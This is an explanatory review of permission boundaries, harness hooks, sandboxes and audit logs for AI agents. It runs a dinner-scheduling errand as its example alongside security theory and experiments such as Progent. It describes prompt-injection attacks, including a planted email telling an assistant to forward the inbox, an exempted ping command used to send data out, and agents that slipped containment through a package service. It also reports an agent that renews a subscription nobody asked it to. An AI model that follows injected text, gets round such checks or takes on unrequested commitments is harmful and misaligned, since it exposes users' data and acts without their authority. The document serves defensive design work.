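# Permission boundaries and audit logs for AI agents that use applications and data

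## How agents reach applications and data

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, has software carry it out and receives the result. People now give agents tasks that involve their own mail, calendars, files and browsers, and the agent usually works with its user's access rights. A permission boundary limits what the agent can reach, and an audit log records what it did. Computer security used both long before language models existed, but they depend on assumptions about programs and their users that agents do not meet.

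### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns that text into action. It runs the model's tools, keeps its session and applies permission rules. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness and compares the source code of eleven harnesses. Their controls differ so much that a buyer can learn almost nothing about a product's boundaries from the fact that it is called an agent. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python around a single command-line tool, and its safety controls are a cap on cost and a cap on steps. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which limits the files, network and processes a program can use.

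Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex runs this cycle. The harness first assembles a prompt, a list of standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out. A tool call for the command line contains the tool's name, the command and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which may take hundreds of calls in one turn.

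Code outside the model opens files on the model's behalf, so there is always a point at which code could block access. Each result becomes part of the input for the model's next choice, so anything the agent reads can change what it does next.

### One request, four access paths

A user might ask an assistant to find the date that the user and a friend, Maya, agreed on for dinner and add it to the calendar. The task requires one fact from one message and should create one calendar entry. The assistant could get the message through any of four access paths, which are routes by which an agent can reach a piece of data.

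The tidiest way for an agent to reach data is through an application interface, which lets a program send requests to the service that holds the data. Such services commonly rely on OAuth, a standard that Hardt (2012) set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* for giving one service limited access to what a person keeps at another. In Hardt's example, a printing service needs someone's photos. Without OAuth, the person gives the printing service their password, which lets it reach everything in the account until the password changes. With OAuth, the person approves a request and the printing service receives an access token, a string that stands for a particular lifetime and scope (the set of things the holder may do). The photo service checks the token when a request arrives, so these limits hold whatever the printing service's software attempts.

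How closely a scope fits the errand depends on what the service offers. If the friends wrote by Gmail, Google's read-only scope covers all of the user's messages and mail settings. A narrower scope covers labels and headers but not message bodies, where the date presumably is. Scopes for add-ons cover messages only while the user is interacting with the add-on, which suits a button beside an open message better than an assistant that has to search. No scope in the list limits access to one correspondent or one month.

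The calendar half of the errand has the same problem, because Google lists no Calendar scope for adding a single event. One scope lets an application view and edit events on all calendars, and another lets it create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns. A cautious designer might choose the scope that lets an application make a secondary calendar and manage events there, though the dinner would then be on a separate calendar.

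Many agents reach such interfaces through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for custom connections between each AI system and each data source. A developer wraps a data source in an MCP server, and the agent's harness acts as the client and calls the server's tools. The sample request in the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) contains little more than a method, a tool name ("search") and an argument ("otters"). MCP requests can carry OAuth tokens, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes support for authorisation optional. Servers that communicate over the web should follow the OAuth rules, while servers that exchange messages with the harness through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead.

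Partway through a task, an agent may need a permission that its token doesn't include. The server should then specify the scope required for the operation, and the client can request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one, so the agent's permissions grow during the task. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, explains that OAuth deployments often assumed short interactions between a user and an application, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time, span several systems and need more privileges as new information comes in.

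The assistant could use the screen instead. The harness takes screenshots, the model interprets them, and the harness moves the pointer and types. Operating systems also provide accessibility functions, meant for screen readers and similar aids, that let a program read the text in other programs' windows and press their buttons. The advantage of using the screen is that the messaging application doesn't have to provide a special interface. But the assistant is exposed to whatever is in view, such as the first lines of other conversations, a notification from the bank, or a document open behind the window. It also has to scroll and click to find the right conversation, and a program that can click on a conversation can also click on "send", which the application will ordinarily treat as the user's own click. Desktop systems ask for permission before a program can record the screen, but Alpert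 (2025) points out in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that anyone who wants an agent to act on the computer has to grant most such permissions.

A shell command can reach even more. The shell is a text interface for running programs, so a harness that offers it as a tool in effect offers most programs on the machine. The assistant might search the home folder for Maya's name, or run a script that queries the calendar. Unless a sandbox restricts it, the command runs under the user's account and can open nearly everything the user can open. Permission to "use the shell" therefore doesn't specify what the assistant may do with it. Alpert's examples of what a user would want to leave out are a password manager, the bank, a file of cloud credentials and the keys that programmers leave in environment variables.

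The assistant could also skip the messaging application and open its stored data. Many desktop messaging programs keep their history in a database on disk, and a short query would find the date faster than clicking through the application. The database may hold every conversation, going back years. A program that reads it directly bypasses the rules that the application applies in its own windows, such as a lock on certain chats. The remaining protections are encryption, if the application encrypts its stored data, and the operating system's own permissions, such as Full Disk Access on the Mac. The assistant would still need another way to create the calendar event.

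An agent can often reach more data than it reads. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses "reachable surface" for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach, and "effective blast radius" for the harm that is still possible after controls are applied. A narrow search through the mail interface may return a single message, so only that message enters the prompt and goes to the company that runs the model, but the token still gives access to the rest of the mailbox until it expires. With a screenshot, everything in view goes to the model, whether or not the task needs it. Limiting one path also does not limit the others. If a user refuses the assistant a mail token but leaves the shell open, the assistant can still reach any copies of that mail on disk.

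### Why desktop permissions fit an agent badly

Desktop operating systems give permissions to users and to programs. A file belongs to a user, and programs the user starts can generally open it. Alpert acknowledges that separate user accounts form a security boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one. An agent started from that account inherits its permissions.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare this with a processor's privilege rings, where the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at ring 0 and ordinary programs run at ring 3 with fewer rights. They find no such division inside an agent. A single model takes in everything, including the user's words, files and tool results, and the harness acts on the model's output with all the user's rights. They argue that operating systems acquired their protections because designers assumed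 a running program may be hostile, while agent developers treated the model as a cooperative component and shipped features first.

A word processor and an agent can both run with their user's rights, but the word processor's developers decided in advance what it does. According to Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, sixty years of access control assumed that trusted code determines the set of requests. The system then had to decide whether a given subject could perform a given operation on a given object. An agent's operations follow a plan that it makes after the user grants authority and changes as results come in. Two plans for the same goal can also need very different permissions. For example, an assistant could search messages on the user's own machine or send them to an outside service for analysis. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still excessive,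 because the first plan reaches the goal without disclosing the messages. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) makes the same point in terms of identity, noting that operating systems assume a stable user with stable intent.

Phone applications declare their permissions in advance, and the user approves them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes something similar for an agent's tools and skills. This is sensible for a tool that does one thing, but an accurate declaration for a general assistant would have to cover nearly everything.

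*AgenticOS* (2026) notes that users authorise tasks, while operating systems grant access to files, networks and processes. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that handles invoices and discovers that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that invoices can still be processed. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. An employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior, and conventional software would stop because the action fell outside its rules. Wei and Xiong trace how such limits get lost when a request is translated into permissions and checks. A user's wish to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that allows sending mail, and then a check that the token is valid, so no step enforces the original restriction to one summary and one recipient.

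One option is to give the agent its own account or machine. Alpert favours cloud environments and virtual machines, and in companies would give agents credentials with fewer permissions than those of the people who start them. This suits coding, where the agent often needs only a copy of the project. It works less well for the dinner errand, because an assistant on a machine without the user's messages cannot find the date. If the user gives it access to messages, someone still has to decide which ones it can read and what information may leave the machine.

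### Prompt injection and hard boundaries

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose a stranger's email in the same mailbox contains an instruction for any assistant to forward recent messages to an outside address. The search for the dinner date returns that email along with Maya's reply, and both enter the prompt as text. Bolin describes role labels in the prompt, such as "developer" and "user", that indicate how much weight the model should give each item. But the model has to apply those weights itself, and Li and colleagues hold that it cannot tell the different inputs apart. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) likewise describes the mixing of instructions and data as unavoidable in agents.

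A model that follows a stranger's instruction does harm only if the agent has the means to carry it out. Alpert uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant that can read and send mail has all three. Wei and Xiong treat prompt injection as an authorisation problem, although it is usually considered a problem of model robustness. In their view, a document containing the words "also copy Bob" is data acting as authority, and they would fix this in the access rules instead of waiting for a model that is harder to fool.

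A hard permission boundary is a limit that code outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. An instruction in the prompt, such as "read only my conversation with Maya", just makes it likelier that the model keeps to that conversation. To enforce the same limit, a harness could reject every search call that isn't restricted to Maya's address. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction. The harness enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt or in a project file affect what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. Some rules remove a tool from the model's context altogether, and others leave the tool available but block matching calls, such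 as a command that deletes files.

Code needs an exact rule to enforce a hard boundary, which Michael and Roesner consider a drawback of deterministic systems generally. In the errand, nobody can specify in advance which message holds the date, since finding it is the task. If the friends settled the date in a group thread, the rule about Maya's address would block the right answer. A second model that judges each call by its apparent purpose could make an exception, but an attacker can influence that judgement through the same text that influences the agent's actions. Silverlock would therefore let inferred intent inform a decision without relying on it for enforcement.

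Silverlock proposes removing capabilities as the task proceeds. When the agent requests protected data, the harness and the network cut off its access to outside destinations before they release the response. The assistant could then read fairly widely, but afterwards it could only create a calendar entry. This is close to information-flow control, in which labels follow data from its source and rules set where the data may go. The rule would also have to cover the call's arguments, because a calendar entry can list guests, who receive invitations. MCP does not supply such a policy. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorisation layer leaves rules about individual tools and their arguments to the harness or the server. None of these boundaries can detect a mistake in a permitted action, such as a calendar entry for the wrong Friday.

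### Where controls and logs can sit

Code could stop or record the task at several layers between the user's request and the disk. In the table, the assistant is assumed to query the message database with a shell command, then create the event through the calendar's interface.

| Layer | Controls that can sit there | What a log there can hold | The dinner errand at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training and instructions, neither of them a hard boundary | The conversation and the model's stated reasons | "Find the date Maya and I agreed on" |
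| Harness | Permission rules, approval prompts, harness hooks | Tool calls with arguments, results and approvals | A shell call containing a query, then a call to create an event |
| Application | Token scopes, account rules, app-level privacy controls | Requests received and records touched | One new calendar event; no trace of the message search |
| Operating system | User accounts, file ownership, permissions for each program | Programs started, permissions granted | A database program running under the user's account |
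| Kernel | Sandbox rules and kernel hooks | Files opened, processes started, network connections | The message database opened, one connection to the calendar service |

A harness hook is a check that the harness runs before or after a tool call to allow, change or refuse it. A kernel hook is a point inside the operating system's core where a program can observe or refuse an operation. App-level privacy controls are protections that an application applies to its own content, such as encryption or blocking screenshots. Silverlock adds controls on the network. Network rules can restrict destinations even for programs started by the agent's programs, as long as their traffic has to pass through the point where the rules apply. Encryption often hides what that traffic contains.

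The layers differ in what they cover and what they can detect. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code's permission rules run inside the harness and apply to every tool, while the kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and all their child processes but not on the built-in tool for reading files. Codex's sandbox is also limited. Bolin notes that it applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Either sandbox therefore restricts only some access paths, so it is not what security theory calls a reference monitor, which checks every access. Approval is a separate setting. Slides from UT Austin divide a permission system into what the agent can access and when it must ask, and a product may be strict about one and lax about the other.

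Lower layers are harder for an agent to bypass, but they show less about what it is trying to do. A kernel log can record that a process opened the message database, whichever script was responsible, but not that the request was about dinner. The harness has the user's request and the query, but may have no record of what a script did after it started. Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what an agent is trying to do and the low-level operations that a system can observe.

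A cross-layer audit log is meant to link the request, the model's decision, the tool call and the resulting system operations, so that an investigator can trace an opened file back to the errand that led to it. Model Context Protocol (2026) already supports part of this by describing fixed names for tracing data, which let one trace follow a tool call from the host application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next. OpenAI recommends that the evidence connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. Silverlock insists that the authoritative records must come from the enforcement points, because injected text that changes an agent's actions can also change the model's account of them. Logs also create a privacy risk, since a complete record of this errand would contain a second copy of the friends' conversation. Silverlock argues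 that useful logging does not require capturing all prompts and responses.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what a permission boundary must satisfy and which guarantees follow, but it cannot show that a shipped product matches the design. Controlled experiments run the same tasks with a check on and off, so they can attribute a fall in successful attacks or finished tasks to the check, though the results are specific to the attacks and tasks the researchers chose. Tests of released products can show whether a documented limit holds, but only for the version tested, which the vendor may replace within weeks. User studies show what people approve when an agent asks. Surveys of organisations show which controls respondents report having, but those controls may not work. A case report can show that a failure is possible and trace how it happened, but it cannot give a failure rate,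 because people seldom report the many runs in which nothing went wrong.

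## What security theory requires of a boundary

Much of the theory researchers now apply to agents dates from the 1970s, when organisations began to share one computer among people with different rights. A user with a legitimate account might be hostile and could run any program on the machine. An agent that has read a stranger's instructions poses a similar problem, because it already has access.

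### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted to keep secret and unclassified material on the same machines. The systems on sale had controls, but their designers had expected accidents rather than attacks. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The permissions form a matrix, with users and programs as rows, the things they might use as columns, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

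Any mechanism that implements this idea must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it checks cannot alter it. It must always be invoked. If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

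Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Anderson's rule about exemptions also applies to agents. Codex's sandbox, for example, doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, so under that rule those servers are part of the boundary.

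Anderson also warned that although an attack test can reveal a flaw, a team's failure to break in leaves the system's security unknown.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Agents make that difficult, because a tool call carries the user's credentials whether the user's words or a stranger's email prompted it. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, since the authority may have changed. An "always allow" button on an approval prompt saves a decision in this way.

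Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs to examine after a privilege is misused. A related principle is to refuse access by default, because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access will usually refuse something legitimate, and a user will complain, whereas an error in a rule that blocks access will usually let something through, which nobody may notice. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that a log could replace prevention, because a clever attacker can undo the stored evidence.

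They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Least privilege also has a gap that matters for agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions that look harmless individually can be risky together. An agent with no access to a sensitive file may still be able to approve someone else's access. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each allowed to make one purchase and will therefore make two, although the task called for one.

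### The confused deputy

A program can stay within its permissions on every access and still do something that nobody authorised. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

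Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Adding checks didn't solve this, because a check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and a ban on the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. The user had no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't supply one.

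In the dinner errand, the assistant is the deputy. Suppose it can read mail, send mail and edit the calendar, and its search returns the stranger's email with the instruction to forward recent messages. If the model follows that instruction, the harness requests the recent messages and then submits a message to send. The mail service allows both requests because a valid token covers the whole mailbox and sending. The assistant then adds the dinner to the calendar as requested. Every check gives the correct result, because the user's assistant is allowed to read, send and create, but none of them tests whether the user wanted the mail forwarded.

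Least privilege would remove the agent's permission to send mail, which the errand doesn't need. But the agent would still need the calendar permission, and it could send text out in invitations to guests.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy in this broad sense: the agent is authorised, but nobody with authority intended the use. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a case where the agent can reach something that the person asking cannot. Its example is an employee who asks a company's assistant for everyone's salaries. The company can prevent that by checking the employee's permissions instead of the agent's. That check would not prevent the problem in the dinner errand, because the user is entitled to read and forward every message involved.

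Capabilities also help less here than they would have at Tymshare, because nobody can give the assistant a capability for Maya's message before the assistant has found it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. They stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the thing to be misused, but an attacker's input can also influence what the deputy does without designating anything. Capabilities would prevent all the attacks only under restrictions that make a programming language useless for almost any practical purpose. Tracking where data came from and what it influenced prevents them all in the formal model.

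That result is hard to apply to an agent, because everything the agent reads passes through one model. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. Everything the assistant did after the mail search, including the dinner entry, would therefore carry the stranger's label.

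In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can't repair a model the way they can repair a compiler, because a model has no internal division between instructions and data. The post passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This works well against the stranger, who has no right to read the mailbox. Taken literally, the rule also blocks the errand, because Maya has no right to edit the user's calendar. The assistant could still send an invitation for the user to accept, as Maya could herself.

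### Seven controls against Anderson's requirements

The table applies Anderson's requirements to seven controls. The entries follow from where each control sits and assume that its developers built it competently.

| Control | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | No: the model may fail to apply it | No: untrusted text enters the same prompt and can override it | No: its effect depends on a model that nobody can fully inspect |
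| Human approval | Partly: people see only the calls that trigger a request | Partly: injected text can shape the request that the person reads | No: nobody can test a person's answer to every request |
| Model that judges actions | Partly: it covers only the calls that the harness sends to it | Partly: its instructions may be out of reach, but it reads text that an attacker can influence | No: no exact specification determines its answers |
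| Harness hook | Partly: it covers tool calls, but not what a script does after it starts | Partly: this holds if the agent cannot edit the hook or its settings | Largely: people can test a short rule, though the harness around it may be large |
| Application's own check | Partly: it covers requests to the application, but not other routes to its stored data | Largely for a remote service; less so for a program on the user's machine | Partly: the rule may be simple, but the application is usually large |
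| Sandbox | Partly: it covers the programs inside it, but not outside tools or services that act for them | Largely: this holds if the kernel enforces it and the agent cannot change its settings | Partly: the rules can be short, but the kernel beneath them is large |
| Kernel hook | Largely: it covers operations of the chosen kind on that machine, but not actions inside remote services | Largely: this holds unless a program takes control of the kernel | Partly: the hook can be small, but it depends on the rest of the kernel |

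Only the rule in the prompt fails all three requirements outright. Li and colleagues, who compared agents with 116 operating-system mechanisms, reach the same conclusion. They rate the sandbox higher than the table does, scoring it as meeting every requirement, because they assess it only on the path it covers. The table also covers the paths around the sandbox and the code beneath it.

The older theory allows for human approval through what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that gives a person the chance to judge an access before it goes ahead. A person may recognise that the user never meant to forward any mail, which no fixed rule can do. But approval only helps if the system asks for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before many commands that could send data out. Its developers had exempted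 the ping command, which could also carry data to an outside server.

A judging model can take the purpose of a task into account on every call, but this makes its decisions less predictable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If the errors were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker might do better by searching for wording that the model misreads.

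For harness hooks, the important distinction is between offering a tool and authorising a particular use of it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised before running it. For example, a refund tool can reject a malformed account number but would accept a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker.

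Mellafe Zuvic's hook, ScopeGate, checks the tool, the permitted values, the amount of money and a key that guards against repeated calls, and it refuses any call that fails. A suite of 48 attacks revealed that an early version let the special value "not a number" pass the test for the maximum amount. Developers could find and fix this error because the check was small and gave the same answer every time, which is the practical value of Anderson's size requirement.

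An application's own check resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem, in which only the subsystem's programs can touch its data and all other access goes through fixed entry points. A mail service on a remote server can work this way, but a desktop messaging program doesn't if other programs can open its database. The service also has to authenticate its callers. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which about 41% offered tools without authentication.

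Sandboxes and kernel hooks cover more but still leave gaps. Garfinkel, who built a sandbox that intercepts programs' requests to the operating system, lists indirect paths to resources and race conditions among the mistakes that let programs get round such tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an indirect path to compromise the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were running in internal tests with some safeguards off. Their direct network connections were restricted, but a shared service for downloading software packages would make outside requests for them. The position paper treats this as a failure of complete mediation, not as proof that containment is impossible. That is a fair reading of the cause, but it also means that a sandbox's security depends on every service it can reach.

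### Purpose and coverage

No single row of the table is enough because of the semantic gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* illustrates this gap with a web browser. The operating system can decide which folders the browser may write to, but only the browser has the information to decide which cookies go to which website. Both checks are useful, but the operating system's kernel can't make the browser's decision because it has no representation of websites.

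In the dinner errand, a harness hook could allow a search for Maya's recent messages and refuse an export of the whole history, but it could not make that distinction if the query were inside a script. A kernel hook still covers the script, but searching for one date and copying ten years of conversations both begin by opening the same file, so the hook can block both or allow both. Counting the bytes read may not separate them, because a thorough search for one date may also read much of the file. Theory therefore predicts that moving checks from the task toward the kernel covers more access paths but leaves less information about the task's purpose.

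A check at an intermediate level can sometimes reduce this problem. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to websites, using information from the websites' developers. The browser has to send a request whatever the agent clicks, and the action is easier to identify from the request than from the click, because the same click can do many different things. This approach would not cover a file on the user's disk.

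Another option is to join the levels. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a "semantic–syscall bridge" that connects the agent's stated actions to the resulting operating-system calls, so that checks can apply at both levels. It lists the components that have to be trustworthy, including the agent kernel, three adapters, a subsystem inside the operating system's kernel and the cryptography. Every component that helps close the semantic gap adds code that someone has to verify, which works against Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small.

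### The objection from usefulness

The main objection to strict boundaries is that they defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to spare people from specifying every step. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that restricting access conflicts with better performance, and point out that good agents routinely act on instructions they find while working. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool. If a user asks for a summary of a software issue that depends on another issue, a helpful agent may summarise both. A rule against following any instructions in retrieved text would block these useful actions as well as attacks.

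A system can grant authority for each task instead of fixing one set of permissions for the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", where GitLab is a site programmers use to manage their work. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write.

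Wei and Xiong would express each grant as a set of effects: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. For the dinner errand, the grant could let the agent search the user's messages and add one calendar entry, but disclose nothing to anyone else, including through invitations. This answers much of the objection, because the agent needs to read broadly but make only one small change. Wei and Xiong prove that this kind of mediation is sound, but only if each tool's description of its effects is true, and they have not measured a deployed system.

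Users won't write a policy for every errand, so the obvious solution is to have a model translate each request into one. Mellafe Zuvic rejects any policy that comes from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy used to check it. That danger is smaller if the translation happens before the agent reads anything except the user's request. The translation can still be wrong, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes verifying it as an open research problem. Follow-up requests are harder because the agent's context by then contains outside text, and clearing the context is safe but discards the agent's work. Early translation is therefore a convincing answer for errands whose effects the user can state at the start, but a much weaker one for open-ended work whose needs emerge along the way.

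### What experiments can test

These arguments lead to predictions that could turn out to be false:

- Prompt rules and judging models should reduce successful attacks without eliminating them, and attackers who adapt to the defence should succeed more often than those who use a fixed set of attacks.
- A harness hook that checks the values in each call should stop nearly all forbidden calls on the path it covers, whichever model is in use. If the shell or the screen remains open, some of the same operations should succeed there.
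- Kernel enforcement should hold however the agent writes its script. Its mistakes should be concentrated in cases where a permitted and a forbidden action use the same files and connections.
- Per-task permissions should let agents finish more work than fixed permissions that block the same attacks. The advantage should shrink when a task's needs become clear only partway through.
- People should make better approval decisions when a request describes an effect, such as "send this message to Alice", than when it shows a command. Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors whenever users had to translate their goals into a very different language.

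## Experiments with checks on tool calls and application requests

### How a hook handles a call

A harness hook runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the harness runs it. Suppose the assistant has found Maya's message and the model proposes a call to a tool named create_event, with a title, a start time, a calendar and a list of guests. The harness separates the tool's name from these values and passes both to the hook, which checks them against its rules. If the hook allows the call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt. If the hook refuses the call, the harness doesn't run it and adds an error message to the prompt, so the model can try something else. The hook can also change the call, for example by deleting the guests, and have the harness run the altered version.

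One short rule could cover the calendar half of the errand:

    allow create_event when calendar = "personal" and guests.length = 0

A call that adds "Dinner with Maya" to the personal calendar with no guests matches the rule and runs. If the stranger's email leads the model to add an outside address as a guest, the call no longer matches, and a hook that refuses everything no rule allows will block it. The model's reasons make no difference because the hook doesn't use them. However, the rule checks each call separately, so it would allow twenty such calendar entries as well as one. To enforce a limit of one, the hook would have to keep a count.

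The harness must also run exactly the request that the hook checked. Silverlock proposes that the harness freeze the complete request, including the recipient and any argument that affects what the call can reach, before the hook checks it.

Developers write many rules that no hook enforces. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that agents load from a project, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Rules that exist only in the prompt can also disappear during a long task, because harnesses summarise long conversations to shorten them. In one set of tests cited in the same paper, the summaries kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. A hook's rules are outside the conversation, so summarising can't remove them.

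*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a proxy between an agent and its tools that allows each call, refuses it or asks the user. In 14 scripted tests, which included attempts to read private keys and delete database tables, the proxy gave the expected decision in 13, with an average delay of 0.198 milliseconds. In the other test, the proxy should have asked the user about a command to delete a temporary folder, but it refused the command because a rule meant to protect the whole disk matched the start of the folder's path. The tests didn't use a model, so they show that most rules worked as written but not whether an agent could still do its job.

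Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a fuller harness and illustrate it with three worked examples instead of measurements. Agentao applies fixed prohibitions first, then restrictions for the current run, and then the rules of the application that contains the agent. Developers can add hooks that refuse a call or ask the user to approve one that would otherwise go ahead. In Agentao's published decision procedure, a call that matches no rule goes ahead unless its tool requires confirmation. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default.

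### Rules written for each task

Users won't write rules for every task, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the rules and ordinary code enforce them. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a policy for that task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed recipient, a maximum number or a text pattern. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

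Some tasks need more permissions than the initial policy grants. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the initial policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent also needs permission to read mail and post messages. But one of the emails it reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent receives both Alice's request and the malicious instruction as text from a tool.

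Progent separates proposing a new policy from approving it. After each tool call, a model decides, without seeing the call's result, whether the policy might need an update. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then looks for a call that the new policy allows but the current one does not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise, the update would widen the agent's permissions and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval.

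For the dinner errand, the first policy could let the agent search for messages from Maya and create an event without guests, leaving the date open because it isn't known yet. If the friends had settled the date in a group thread, Progent could ask the user to approve a wider search.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o to run the agent and to write the policies. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without Progent. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten scenarios, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on that benchmark involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those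 of tools the task needed.

In the main experiments, a simulated user approved every request to widen the policy, so the improvement came from the policies the model wrote, and these figures don't test the solver's guarantee. The first policy, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Fewer attacks succeeded when Progent automatically rejected every request to widen the policy than when it approved them all. Human review reduced the rate to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers or add a malicious address.

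*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this dependence on a model, arguing that malicious text in a tool's result could lead the policy-writing model to relax its own restrictions. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the wider policy. Shi and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the updating model, including some that an automated system adapted to the defence, and found only marginal increases in attack success even when every wider policy was approved. As predicted, adaptive attacks did better than fixed ones, but the difference was small.

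Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo widened permissions. At that rate, a short task would need few approvals, but a long one with 200 updates would produce about 12 approval requests. Progent also adds model calls: one to write the first policy, at least one after each tool call to consider an update, and another whenever it drafts an update.

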